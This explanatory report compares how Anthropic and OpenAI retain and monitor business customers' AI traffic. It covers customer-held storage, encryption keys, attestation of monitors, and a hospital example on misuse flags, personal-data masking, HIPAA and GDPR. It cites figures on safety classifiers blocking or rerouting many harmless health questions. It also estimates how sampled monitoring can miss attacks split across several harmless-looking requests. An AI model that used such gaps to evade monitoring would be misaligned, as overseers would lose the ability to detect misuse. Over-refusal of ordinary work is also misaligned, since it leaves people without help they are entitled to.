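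Both companies have since designed alternatives. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, described EFS in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

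It still helps if the provider holds the data itself. It can then compare traffic from several customers when an attacker spreads a campaign over stolen accounts at different companies. It also doesn't have to trust the customer to preserve the evidence, which matters if the attacker is inside the customer's organisation. Storing the data with an independent cloud company would also remove the need to trust the customer, but it wouldn't necessarily let the provider compare traffic across customers.

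### What protects the stored conversations

Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags something as potentially harmful. The page gives this only as an example and doesn't list any other grounds.

Every time a reviewer opens a conversation, the system records it in a log that reviewers can't alter or suppress. According to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026), the tools also stop reviewers from exporting or downloading what they read. Lutkus, a lawyer, noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" this logging and asked whether it had tracked such access before. The question is fair for customers whose data Anthropic already stored, but customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had no stored conversations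 for reviewers to open.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep material longer. It can also keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

Anthropic calls these exceptions rare, but a large customer could still have many of them. Suppose a firm sends 100,000 harmless requests a day. Anthropic would hold three million of them at any time. If its systems flagged 0.05%, the rate of the weapons classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would flag 50 a day. If Anthropic kept each one for the full two years, it would eventually hold 36,500 harmless flagged requests from that firm. The real number could be much lower or higher, because Anthropic hasn't published a flag rate for these reviews. A law firm that works on computer crime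 would probably have a larger share of its requests flagged than most customers.

Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and receive logs of who opened their data. If a customer withdraws its key, the stored text becomes unreadable, which helps if the customer leaves or suspects a breach. The key gives less protection while monitoring is running. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the provider's software has to unlock the data to scan it, wherever the data are.

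Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data and to use it only for safety. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that Anthropic has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. If customers believe these statements, they need not suspect that safety was a pretext for collecting training data. The retained data could still be stolen or subject to a court order.

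Customers had to take most of these protections on trust. In July, Anthropic's retention page still referred readers to the company's white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, for the threats it had considered and the matching privacy controls. By December, the page no longer mentioned the paper.

### How customers reacted

Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 within a day. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the new requirements and that the concerns centred on customer data and confidential information. Microsoft had another reason to worry, because Anthropic is a competitor whose staff might read a Microsoft engineer's conversation if it was flagged.

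Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to its customers as a preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. An administrator has to turn the preview on. Microsoft warns that the model's provider controls how the data are stored and processed, and that processing may take place outside the customer's region.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, took a similar approach in its coding assistant. When it added Fable 5, it left the model off by default for business customers and treated turning it on as acceptance of the 30-day rule (GitHub, 2026). The other Claude models on the service stayed under ZDR. Leaving Fable 5 off by default was a sensible way to prevent accidents, since a programmer choosing from a menu of models may not know that one has different data terms.

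Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 at all, according to the DeepLearning.AI comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI models, also declined. It would not run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have stored the private questions, which must stay secret for the tests to work.

Banks, law firms and healthcare companies had more practical objections. If Anthropic stores their clients' data, they have to tell those clients, and they may have to change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Human review is also a problem, because some firms work under rules on who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. Their own employees have the training and clearance to read such material, but an Anthropic reviewer may not, even if the reviewer is honest and all access is logged.

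Lutkus told lawyers that they must understand the risks of the technology they use, as well as keep their clients' information confidential. Forrester warned that a software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. A hospital that never chose Fable might then have its data stored for 30 days because its transcription company chose the model. Forrester recommends asking suppliers which models they use and writing limits on data retention into supplier contracts.

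In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to threaten its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The reaction had already started, since Microsoft had restricted Fable two months earlier. Anthropic still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Its willingness to lose sales is some evidence that it believed its safety argument.

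OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, didn't follow. Less than a week later, it reaffirmed zero data retention for business customers and previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing. It criticised unnamed "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI stood to gain customers from the comparison. The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, responded that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on monitoring data in infrastructure they control, The Stack reported.

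### What the Covered Models page provides now

Anthropic now applies the June rule to a standing category of models. *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The list has six entries: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated on 9 June; version 5.1 of each, designated on 31 August; and version 5.2 of each, designated on 9 November. Anthropic decides which models to add, so a company planning to move to a future Claude model can't assume that zero data retention (ZDR) will be available for it.

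By default, Anthropic still keeps prompts and replies, now for "at least" 30 days, and automated systems review them. ZDR remains unavailable in any workspace with access to a Covered Model. But since September, eligible customers have been able to use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications, until they can move to EFS. Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts those who qualify, and others can apply. Some companies that build products on Claude can offer the option to their own business customers.

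The exemption changes only how Anthropic stores and reviews data. Real-time classifiers and the usage rules still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. At GitHub, it lasts until the end of 2026. After that, eligible customers will need EFS to keep using Fable 5 and 5.1.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. For these customers, Anthropic is running its most capable public models for months without the stored traffic it says it needs to catch split-up attacks and stolen keys. It may have judged that established companies using Claude internally pose little risk of deliberate misuse. That would be reasonable, but the missing traffic would also make it harder to catch a thief using one of their keys.

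## Monitoring without the provider holding the data

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) are attempts to monitor business traffic over several weeks without the provider storing it. In both, the text can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, the provider's software looks for patterns in it, and the customer's staff review what the software flags. OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September.

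### A bank's requests under OpenAI's system

Before PSP, OpenAI's classifiers judged each exchange from a ZDR customer separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes PSP as extending those protections across related exchanges. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a US consultancy, adds details from OpenAI's implementation guide. Take a bank employee who asks GPT-6 Astra about a flaw in remote-access software and, some days later, about what security tools can detect. The process is roughly this:

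1. Real-time classifiers score each exchange and can block a reply, as they would under ordinary ZDR.
2. If a safety classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank may not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
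3. Automated systems examine related exchanges for a pattern.
4. If they find one, the bank gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity.
5. The bank investigates using its own records. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can appeal, and can share the text if it wants to.

Step 2 limits what PSP can find. The system is meant to catch attacks whose parts look harmless, but if no classifier refers a part, only sampling can preserve it. Convective gives no sampling rate. If it were 5%, an attacker who needs eight harmless-looking exchanges would have about a 6% chance of leaving two or more in storage, and a single exchange shows no pattern. An attacker who needs 200 would leave about ten. Sampling therefore works better against long campaigns than short ones. OpenAI could set the classifier to refer anything faintly suspicious,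 which would preserve more of each attack but also more harmless text.

### Anthropic's three options

EFS can keep the monitoring data in the customer's account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under the customer's keys, access rules and audit logs. According to Anthropic, automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

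Customers opt in separately to storing data in their own cloud, managing their own keys, and fully automated review. A company could therefore use part of EFS while Anthropic still stored its data or Anthropic's reviewers could still read flagged conversations. A hospital whose software supplier says it "has EFS" would still need to ask which options the supplier turned on.

Anthropic says that EFS requires no human review by its employees, which doesn't quite rule such review out. Anthropic's announcement quotes Scott DePasquale, whom Help Net Security identifies as the head of a group representing security chiefs at the largest US banks. He said the group's members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but the announcement doesn't list those conditions.

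| | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | The customer's cloud storage; OpenAI also offers a version that uses its own storage | The customer's cloud storage, if the customer opts in |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can; OpenAI's key alone then can't decrypt a record | The customer, if it opts in |
| What software reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
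| What reaches the provider | A category and a severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, with fully automated review turned on |
| Who pays | The customer, for its own storage; the announcement gives no price for PSP | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer's cloud provider bills it for storage, reads, writes and outgoing data |

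Anthropic hasn't said where its monitoring software runs. In at least some setups, the text probably leaves the customer's account for analysis, because there is a charge for outgoing data, which cloud companies generally apply when data leave their network or region. But Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote in August that the company would provide the automated systems to customers, which could mean the software runs inside their accounts.

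### OpenAI's five data settings

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies from its programming interface for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. OpenAI's documentation describes five alternatives:

- Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and replies out of those logs. Features that need stored data, such as saved responses, still work.
- Zero Data Retention does the same, and also overrides any instruction from the customer's software to save a response.
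- Zero Data Retention with PSP adds automated monitoring across exchanges. The customer has to set up its own storage first.
- Private Retention with PSP, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, puts the text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests, but no person reads them unless the law requires it.
- Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and lets its staff read it.

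Safety Retention is the only one of the five that lets people at OpenAI routinely read flagged text. This comparison excludes images that may show child sexual abuse.

OpenAI, rather than the customer, decides whether Private Retention or Safety Retention applies. It reserves the right to withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from particular customers on particular models after telling them in writing. It promises to impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it sets no such condition for Private Retention.

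OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than its August announcement suggested, because OpenAI's terms allow it to subject individual customers to the kind of retention it had criticised. This would still be narrower than Anthropic's June rule, which covered every customer of the affected models.

The documentation also doesn't make clear who controls the keys for Private Retention. In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own systems with keys that the customer controls. The settings page describes the logs as encrypted but doesn't specify whether customers hold the keys. The exception for legally required review suggests that someone can decrypt the logs, perhaps only with the customer's help.

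Some data is stored even under plain ZDR. ZDR doesn't cover OpenAI's separate file feature, so files uploaded through it stay with OpenAI until the customer deletes them. A law firm with ZDR could therefore still have a large archive of contracts at OpenAI. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results on its GPU servers for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts, and outside services that a model contacts follow their own retention rules.

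### The text has to become readable somewhere

Cryptographers have methods for computing on data without decrypting it, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes them as still impractical for large language models. Some computer therefore has to decrypt the stored records before the monitoring software can process them. Whether the provider's staff could also read the decrypted records depends on who controls that computer and what runs on it.

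Holding the encryption keys gives a customer only limited control over who can read its data. In the setup described in OpenAI's general guide to key management, the master key always stays in the customer's account at a cloud company, but the customer gives OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. OpenAI's software can then unlock data without possessing the key. Until the customer cancels that permission, anyone who controls the software that uses it may be able to read the text.

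OpenAI argued in August that its staff can't read the content because they have no copy of the keys. If PSP's keys work as the guide describes, that argument is incomplete, because OpenAI also has to show that only the monitoring software can use the permission and that this software doesn't pass the text on.

Confidential computing is one way to show this. It relies on a processor that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, and it could work for a monitor like this:

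1. The processor sets aside an isolated area and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator can't look inside.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. This check is called remote attestation.
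4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to the isolated area only.
5. The monitor decrypts the records, looks for patterns and sends out an alert. The readable text never leaves the isolated area.

The fingerprint identifies the software, but it can't show that the software is harmless. An approved monitor might have a bug that copies a sentence of the prompt into its alert to OpenAI. The customer, or an auditor it trusts, would have to inspect the program, especially what it can send out.

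Updates make this harder, because every new version has a new fingerprint. Developers change monitoring classifiers often. Anthropic replaced one on Fable 5 in July and another in August. If customers had to approve each version, the monitor would be slow to catch new jailbreaks, but if they agreed in advance to accept any version the provider signs, they would have to trust the provider again.

Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, says in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the open problems include software updates, appeals, incidents and which parts of the system a customer has to trust. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, partly answers the last of these. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI on confidential hardware, but their users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, outside network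 operators and the abuse monitoring itself. The protection is therefore weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

Neither company mentions isolated hardware or attestation in its announcement of the monitoring system. They also don't explain who may inspect the software or approve its updates. OpenAI's announcement came before its technical white paper on PSP, which its documentation now cites.

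OpenAI does promise confidential computing for a separate product, Private Inference. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Private Inference isolates a customer's data while the main model is working on them. PSP doesn't cover that stage. Even if OpenAI sealed the monitor perfectly, its ordinary servers would already have processed the same text in readable form to answer the request. OpenAI sells PSP and Private Inference together under the name Private Intelligence.

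### Compared with keeping nothing

Anthropic describes EFS as having the privacy of zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI says PSP preserves ZDR's protections. Both descriptions are fair as far as the provider's employees are concerned, if the customer turns on the right options and the software works as intended.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a hacker inside the provider's systems can read only what passes through during the break-in. A hacker who took over a monitor that can decrypt stored records might also be able to read the past 30 days of data. Strong attestation would make this much harder, so the risk depends partly on whether the monitoring uses it.

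Both systems also create a record that ZDR would not. Convective points out that PSP customers hold up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges, which their own access controls and retention policies have to cover. This changes little for a bank that already logs everything its staff type into AI tools, but it leaves a law firm that deliberately keeps no drafts with records that an opponent in a lawsuit can request or a thief can steal.

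The customer is still better off than if the provider held the record. The New York Times' lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to the LessWrong essay. A court that wanted text from a bank's own storage would more naturally ask the bank, which could object.

OpenAI's alerts reveal very little about a prompt. If there were, say, ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take only 40 forms, far too few to reconstruct a prompt. But OpenAI also knows which customer each alert concerns, so a run of severe biology alerts from a drug company might hint at an unannounced project. OpenAI says its existing ZDR systems produce similar signals, so this isn't a new kind of exposure.

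### Costs and duties that move to the customer

Storage is cheap. Suppose a company's agents produce 200 gigabytes of text a day and EFS keeps all of it for 30 days, or 6,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, storage costs $120 a month. If the monitor runs outside the account and reads each record once, transferring the data out at nine cents per gigabyte adds $540 a month. If it rereads the whole window every day, the transfers instead add $16,200. These prices are illustrative, but the bill depends mostly on where the monitor runs and how often it rereads the data, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed either.

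Investigating alerts probably costs more. If a company received 50 alerts a day and each took 20 minutes, the work would occupy two full-time employees. Large banks already have security teams, and many of Anthropic's regulated customers asked to have their own staff do the review. But a small software company may have nobody who can tell preparations for an attack from a system administrator's ordinary questions.

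Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He says that under OpenAI's design the provider holds the alert but the customer has to investigate it, and that this doesn't reduce the amount of forensic work. He adds that PSP is not a forensic record. Because it stores only referred and sampled exchanges, an investigator might find an alarming question without the ones before and after it. To fill the gaps, the customer would have to keep fuller logs itself, which some ZDR customers were trying to avoid.

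OpenAI already makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for their users' behaviour and for any legally required moderation and reporting. Alerts could add to that responsibility, because if a company ignored one and an attack followed, the victims could argue that it had been warned, much as the families in Tumbler Ridge argue about OpenAI.

If a dishonest administrator runs both the cloud storage and the AI tools, they may receive the full alert about their own activity. OpenAI's index might show that the administrator had deleted records, but not what the records contained.

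### What a category and a severity leave out

OpenAI can't tell a false alarm from a real attack by category and severity alone. It can ask the customer for an explanation or for the text, but a refusal is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose 100 customers trigger alerts and ten of them are misusing the model. All ten refuse to share their text, and so do 30 of the innocent customers, because they owe their clients confidentiality. Suspending everyone who refused would cut off those 30 innocent customers along with the ten guilty ones. An innocent customer that wants to clear its name has to show OpenAI the text that PSP was supposed to keep private.

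The provider also loses the examples it needs to improve its classifiers. Anthropic could train a classifier against the Amazon bypass in July because Amazon's researchers had told it about the technique. If a PSP alert concerns a new jailbreak, OpenAI learns how it worked only if the customer passes on the wording. OpenAI also cannot compare prompts from different customers to link their alerts to one attacker.

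These losses are limited because both companies still store text from other users. A jailbreak that spreads widely will probably appear in that text, but one that an attacker uses only through an account stolen from a bank may not.

Customers could report whether each alert was right, without sharing any text. A provider could use those reports to work out the precision of its alerts, though not how many attacks it misses. Neither company's announcement includes a precision figure, a catch rate or a false positive rate for monitoring across requests, so buyers can't yet tell how much protection they get for the extra work.

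### How far the rollouts have got

PSP is further along than EFS. Convective reports that OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, and OpenAI's documentation now lists the PSP settings alongside the older ones. Only eligible business and API customers can use it. The Next Web notes that personal ChatGPT plans never had ZDR and keep their existing data settings.

Private Inference is at an earlier stage. Sam Altman announced on 25 November that OpenAI had started testing it with a small group of customers. The company calls it an alpha version and hasn't published a price. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI is adding the confidential computing capacity it needs for a wider release but has given no date.

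Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available later in the autumn, but in late November its page on Covered Models still described a future rollout in phases "beginning in Fall 2026". Until EFS reaches them, eligible customers can keep using Fable under the temporary ZDR exemption, which Anthropic first offered for Fable 5 and 5.1 and has since extended to 5.2.

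## Sensitive records: what a misuse monitor does not protect

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 discharge letters to a frontier model and asks for a short summary of each. A discharge letter tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, so it usually contains a name, a date of birth, diagnoses and medications. A misuse monitor checks whether somebody is seeking dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. The hospital isn't seeking that kind of help, so the monitor should pass every letter.

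Much could still go wrong without changing the text the classifier reads, so the classifier can't detect it. The hospital might have no legal right to use the letters for this purpose. An employee might have added her ex-husband's letter out of curiosity. The hospital's software might send one Mr Patel's summary to another Mr Patel's doctor, or a thief might copy the summaries from a badly protected folder. A check on an AI agent's actions might stop an email to a stranger, but it would need the hospital's own records to tell the two Mr Patels apart.

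### Five flagged letters

The monitor can also flag harmless letters. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would flag five of the 10,000. If the hospital used Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) with standard settings, the following could happen:

1. The system blocks the five requests, unless the hospital's developers have switched on fallback. Five summaries are missing or come from a weaker model.
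2. Anthropic stores all 10,000 letters for 30 days, as it does for every Covered Model.
3. It can keep the flagged letters for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*
4. One of Anthropic's approved reviewers may open a flagged letter, and the system logs the access.

Anthropic applies the longer periods to chats that its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy. It doesn't say whether every block or fallback counts as such a flag.

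Other settings change what the companies keep for monitoring:

| Setup | The 9,995 other letters | The five flagged letters | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, standard retention | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged letters |
| Anthropic's API with ZDR (not normally available for Fable) | Nothing | Up to 2 years | Kept; no separate period given |
| OpenAI's API, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed to prevent harm | In the same logs |
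| OpenAI's API, Modified Retention | Nothing | Nothing | No time limit |

Modified Retention is OpenAI's collective name for ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring.

As the second row shows, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lets the company keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, even under ZDR or its special arrangement for health data. OpenAI's ordinary ZDR has no such exception for text unless OpenAI imposes Safety Retention on the customer.

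### Why medical text may be flagged more often

Five is probably too low for a hospital, because the 0.05% figure covers traffic on all subjects. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 500 ordinary health questions in the days after its launch. The system sent 243 of them (48.6%) to the weaker model. The share was 88.9% for cancer questions, 68.0% for infectious disease questions and 95% for questions containing the word "survive". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of those 243, which suggests that most were harmless.

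Anthropic had deliberately set the classifier behind these figures to block almost all biology, and it loosened that classifier in August. If discharge letters triggered fallbacks as often as the 500 questions did, and the change cut fallbacks by the 85% that Anthropic measured in its own tests, about 730 of the 10,000 letters would still trigger one. The true number could be far lower, since a request to summarise a letter differs from a question about surviving cancer, and Anthropic rewrote the rules partly to help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Virology and toxicology remain restricted, so letters about a poisoning or an unusual infection seem the most likely to trigger a fallback. A hospital could estimate its own rate by testing a few hundred invented letters first.

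### Scores and images

A classifier score reveals much less than a letter. OpenAI's classifier record includes details such as the type of classifier, the date, a count and a confidence score, but not the customer's text or any summary of it. A record such as "Biology, 0.93, 14 March" doesn't name anyone, but someone with the hospital's own logs could match it to a patient.

OpenAI can still end the hospital's contract if the scores indicate persistent or material violations of its policies, according to its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which forms part of that contract. A clinic for tropical infections could repeatedly trigger false biology flags, and under Modified Retention OpenAI would have no stored text to check them against. The clinic would have to explain the flags itself, as a bank would have to explain an alert from Private Safety Processing.

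OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, even under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Private Retention. Without this exception, a promise to store nothing would protect people who send such images. But hospitals have legitimate photographs of undressed children, for instance to document a rash, a burn or suspected abuse. If a discharge letter included one and the classifier flagged it by mistake, someone at OpenAI would look at a child's medical photograph. The hospital can avoid this by sending only the text of its letters.

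### A classifier that looks for personal data

Finding the patient's details in a letter takes a different classifier from the one used to detect misuse. OpenAI released a classifier for personal details, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, so the hospital could mask names and addresses before sending a letter to the provider, whose misuse monitor runs only after the letter arrives.

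Privacy Filter has eight labels: private person, address, email, phone number, web address and date, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It gives every token in the text one of five position tags:

- B for the beginning of a span (a stretch of text with one label)
- I for the inside
- E for the end
- S for a span of a single token
- O for text outside any span

Each of the eight labels has its own version of the first four tags, so there are 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes. If each word were one token, "Ana de Souza went home" would be tagged B, I, E, O, O, and the first three tags would belong to the private-person label.

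Choosing the likeliest tag for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives "Ana" a 90% chance of B and 10% of O, "de" 60% of O and 40% of I, and "Souza" 90% of E and 10% of O. The likeliest tags are B, O, E, a span that begins and then stops without an end. Privacy Filter compares whole sequences and allows only valid ones. With these numbers there are two:

B, I, E: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324

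O, O, O: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006

It therefore masks the whole name. The real calculation also includes settings that the hospital can adjust, much like a threshold, to mask more text and miss less, or the reverse.

In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports that Privacy Filter caught 98.0% of the personal tokens in a large synthetic benchmark, and that 94.0% of the tokens it marked were correct. The harmonic mean of these two figures, known as F1, is 96.0%. OpenAI also publishes a corrected F1 of 97.4%, which excludes spans that the filter marked and the benchmark didn't, if another OpenAI model judged them to be personal data. It didn't correct for apparent misses in the same way, because human reviewers agreed with that model's judgements on those only 85% of the time.

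A second test used invented medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to the hospital's letters. The filter caught only 79.5% of the personal tokens, and only 41.4% of the tokens it marked were scored as correct. The second figure is misleadingly low, because the test counts only the details of the person asking, so correctly masking somebody else's name is scored as a mistake. After OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, F1, which combines the two measures, rose from 54.5% to 96.2%. A hospital that wants similar results would have to label some of its own letters for training.

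The filter also depends heavily on nearby words. In another synthetic test, it caught 89.4% of dates when a phrase before the date explained what it was, but 22.0% of dates that stood alone. For phone numbers, the rates were 91.9% and 31.8%. Discharge letters often put such details in a header or a table, where the explanation may be missing or several lines away. OpenAI also warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, so some groups of patients would get less protection.

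Small miss rates add up over 10,000 letters. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a masking tool for clinical notes, counts an average of 7.4 identifiers in each of 1,381 notes from Stanford Medicine. At that density, the letters would contain 74,000 identifiers. A catch rate of 98% would leave about 1,500 of them in place, and a rate of 79.5% about 15,200. If the misses were independent, the share of letters with at least one identifier left would be

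1 − 0.98^7.4 ≈ 14%

in the first case and about 82% in the second. These are rough estimates, because OpenAI's rates count tokens and the Stanford figure counts whole identifiers. The *TIDE 2.0* tool itself caught 88% on the Stanford notes.

The hospital has a list of its patients' names, which a general-purpose filter lacks. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) includes a test of deid, a program that uses lists of patients, staff and local places. Deid caught 96.7% of the identifiers in 2,434 nursing notes when given lists made for those notes, though about a quarter of what it marked was harmless. Before sending a letter, the hospital could look up the patient's name, address and date of birth in its own database and search the letter for them.

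Large language models do well at this task too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3.2 caught 98.3% of the identifying details in notes about children with cancer, while an earlier Stanford masking tool caught 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar catch rate to DeepSeek and wrongly marked 679 items, compared with DeepSeek's 2,264. But a hospital that uses Sonnet to remove names still has to send it notes containing those names, so the hospital needs the same contract as for the summaries. It could instead run DeepSeek on its own computers if they were powerful enough.

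Too much masking also causes harm. A filter that mistakes the "Addison" in "Addison's disease" for a person's name removes the diagnosis, and the summary may then leave it out.

### Why a letter without names can still identify someone

Even if every name were masked, the letters wouldn't be anonymous. Suppose each one still gives the discharge date and the patient's age and sex. A hospital that writes 10,000 letters a year discharges about 27 people a day. If their ages were spread evenly over 70 years and both sexes were equally common, about 83% of them would be the only person of their age and sex discharged that day. A neighbour who saw a 58-year-old woman come home on 14 March could probably pick out her letter and read the rest of it. A rare disease, an unusual job or a newspaper report of an accident can identify a patient from even fewer details.

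OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no label for age, diagnosis or occupation. It masks a date only if it classifies the date as identifying a private person, and OpenAI designed it to leave much of the surrounding context unmasked. OpenAI states that the filter is not an anonymisation tool or a compliance certification, and recommends human review for medical text.

The law also requires more than removing names. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The identifiers include most places smaller than a state and all parts of dates relating to the patient except the year. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is personal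 if anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If the hospital replaces each name with a code and keeps the list of codes, the letters are still personal data, at least for the hospital.

Masking is still worthwhile. If the provider keeps five flagged letters for two years, a reviewer or a thief learns less from them once the names are masked.

### What the law requires of the hospital and the provider

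HIPAA and the GDPR divide the work in similar ways:

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Covered entity | Controller, which decides why and how to use the data |
| The AI provider | Business associate | Processor, which acts for the controller |
| Contract between them | Business associate agreement (BAA) | Data processing agreement |
| What the hospital needs | A permitted purpose, such as treatment; for most other purposes, it may share only the minimum necessary | A legal basis, plus a specific condition for using health data |
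| What the provider must do | Use the data only as the contract and the law allow, protect them and report breaches to the hospital | Follow the hospital's documented instructions, protect the data and report breaches to the hospital |
| After a serious breach | The hospital tells patients within 60 days | The hospital tells the regulator within 72 hours, and patients if the risk to them is high |

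The purpose for which records are used matters as much as the contract. Summarising a letter for the patient's own doctor is part of treatment, and HIPAA doesn't require the patient's permission for that. The treatment rule wouldn't cover using the same letters to develop a product for sale, even with the same model and BAA. Under the GDPR, a hospital must also assess the risks to patients before it starts processing health records on a large scale.

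Monitoring does not fit neatly into the GDPR's roles of controller and processor. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API, but a processor that decides its own purposes for using data becomes the controller for that processing. A provider arguably does this when it keeps a patient's letter for two years to enforce its own usage policy, so the hospital's lawyers should ask which role the provider claims.

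A European hospital also has to consider where its data go, because the GDPR restricts transfers outside the European Economic Area. OpenAI can store and process API text in Europe for customers with Modified Retention or one of its two monitored retention settings, and it charges 10% more for this on recent models. OpenAI's commitment to keep data in Europe doesn't cover metadata that contain no customer content. Classifier scores seem to fit that description, so they may leave Europe even if the letters are kept there.

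### Which products the health contracts cover

Signing a BAA doesn't bring everything a company sells under it. These are the main routes by which the letters could reach a model:

| Route | Does the AI company's BAA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Claude API, HIPAA-ready | Yes, including Covered Models such as Fable |
| Claude API with ZDR | Yes, but normally without Covered Models |
| Claude API, standard settings | No |
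| Claude chat on an Enterprise plan | Yes, once the plan's owner accepts the BAA and activates the HIPAA setting |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Yes, with the HIPAA configuration on the Azure subscription |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform | No; the hospital needs the cloud company's own contract |
| OpenAI API with Modified Retention | Yes, for listed functions |
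| OpenAI API, default settings | No |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, or Enterprise with a Regulated Workspace | Yes, for listed features |
| ChatGPT Business and ordinary personal plans | No |

The setup described at the start, Fable on the standard API, would therefore be a mistake for a US hospital. In *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, Anthropic tells customers not to submit patient data that way. The HIPAA-ready version adds a contract, access controls and audit logs, but Anthropic can still keep all the letters for 30 days and flagged ones for two years.

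The obvious way to process 10,000 letters is to submit them as a batch, which the provider processes in the background. Anthropic excludes batches from its business associate agreement and blocks them for HIPAA-ready customers, so the hospital would have to send the letters one by one. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* includes batches, but like uploaded files, they fall outside zero data retention, so the letters would stay at OpenAI until the hospital deleted them.

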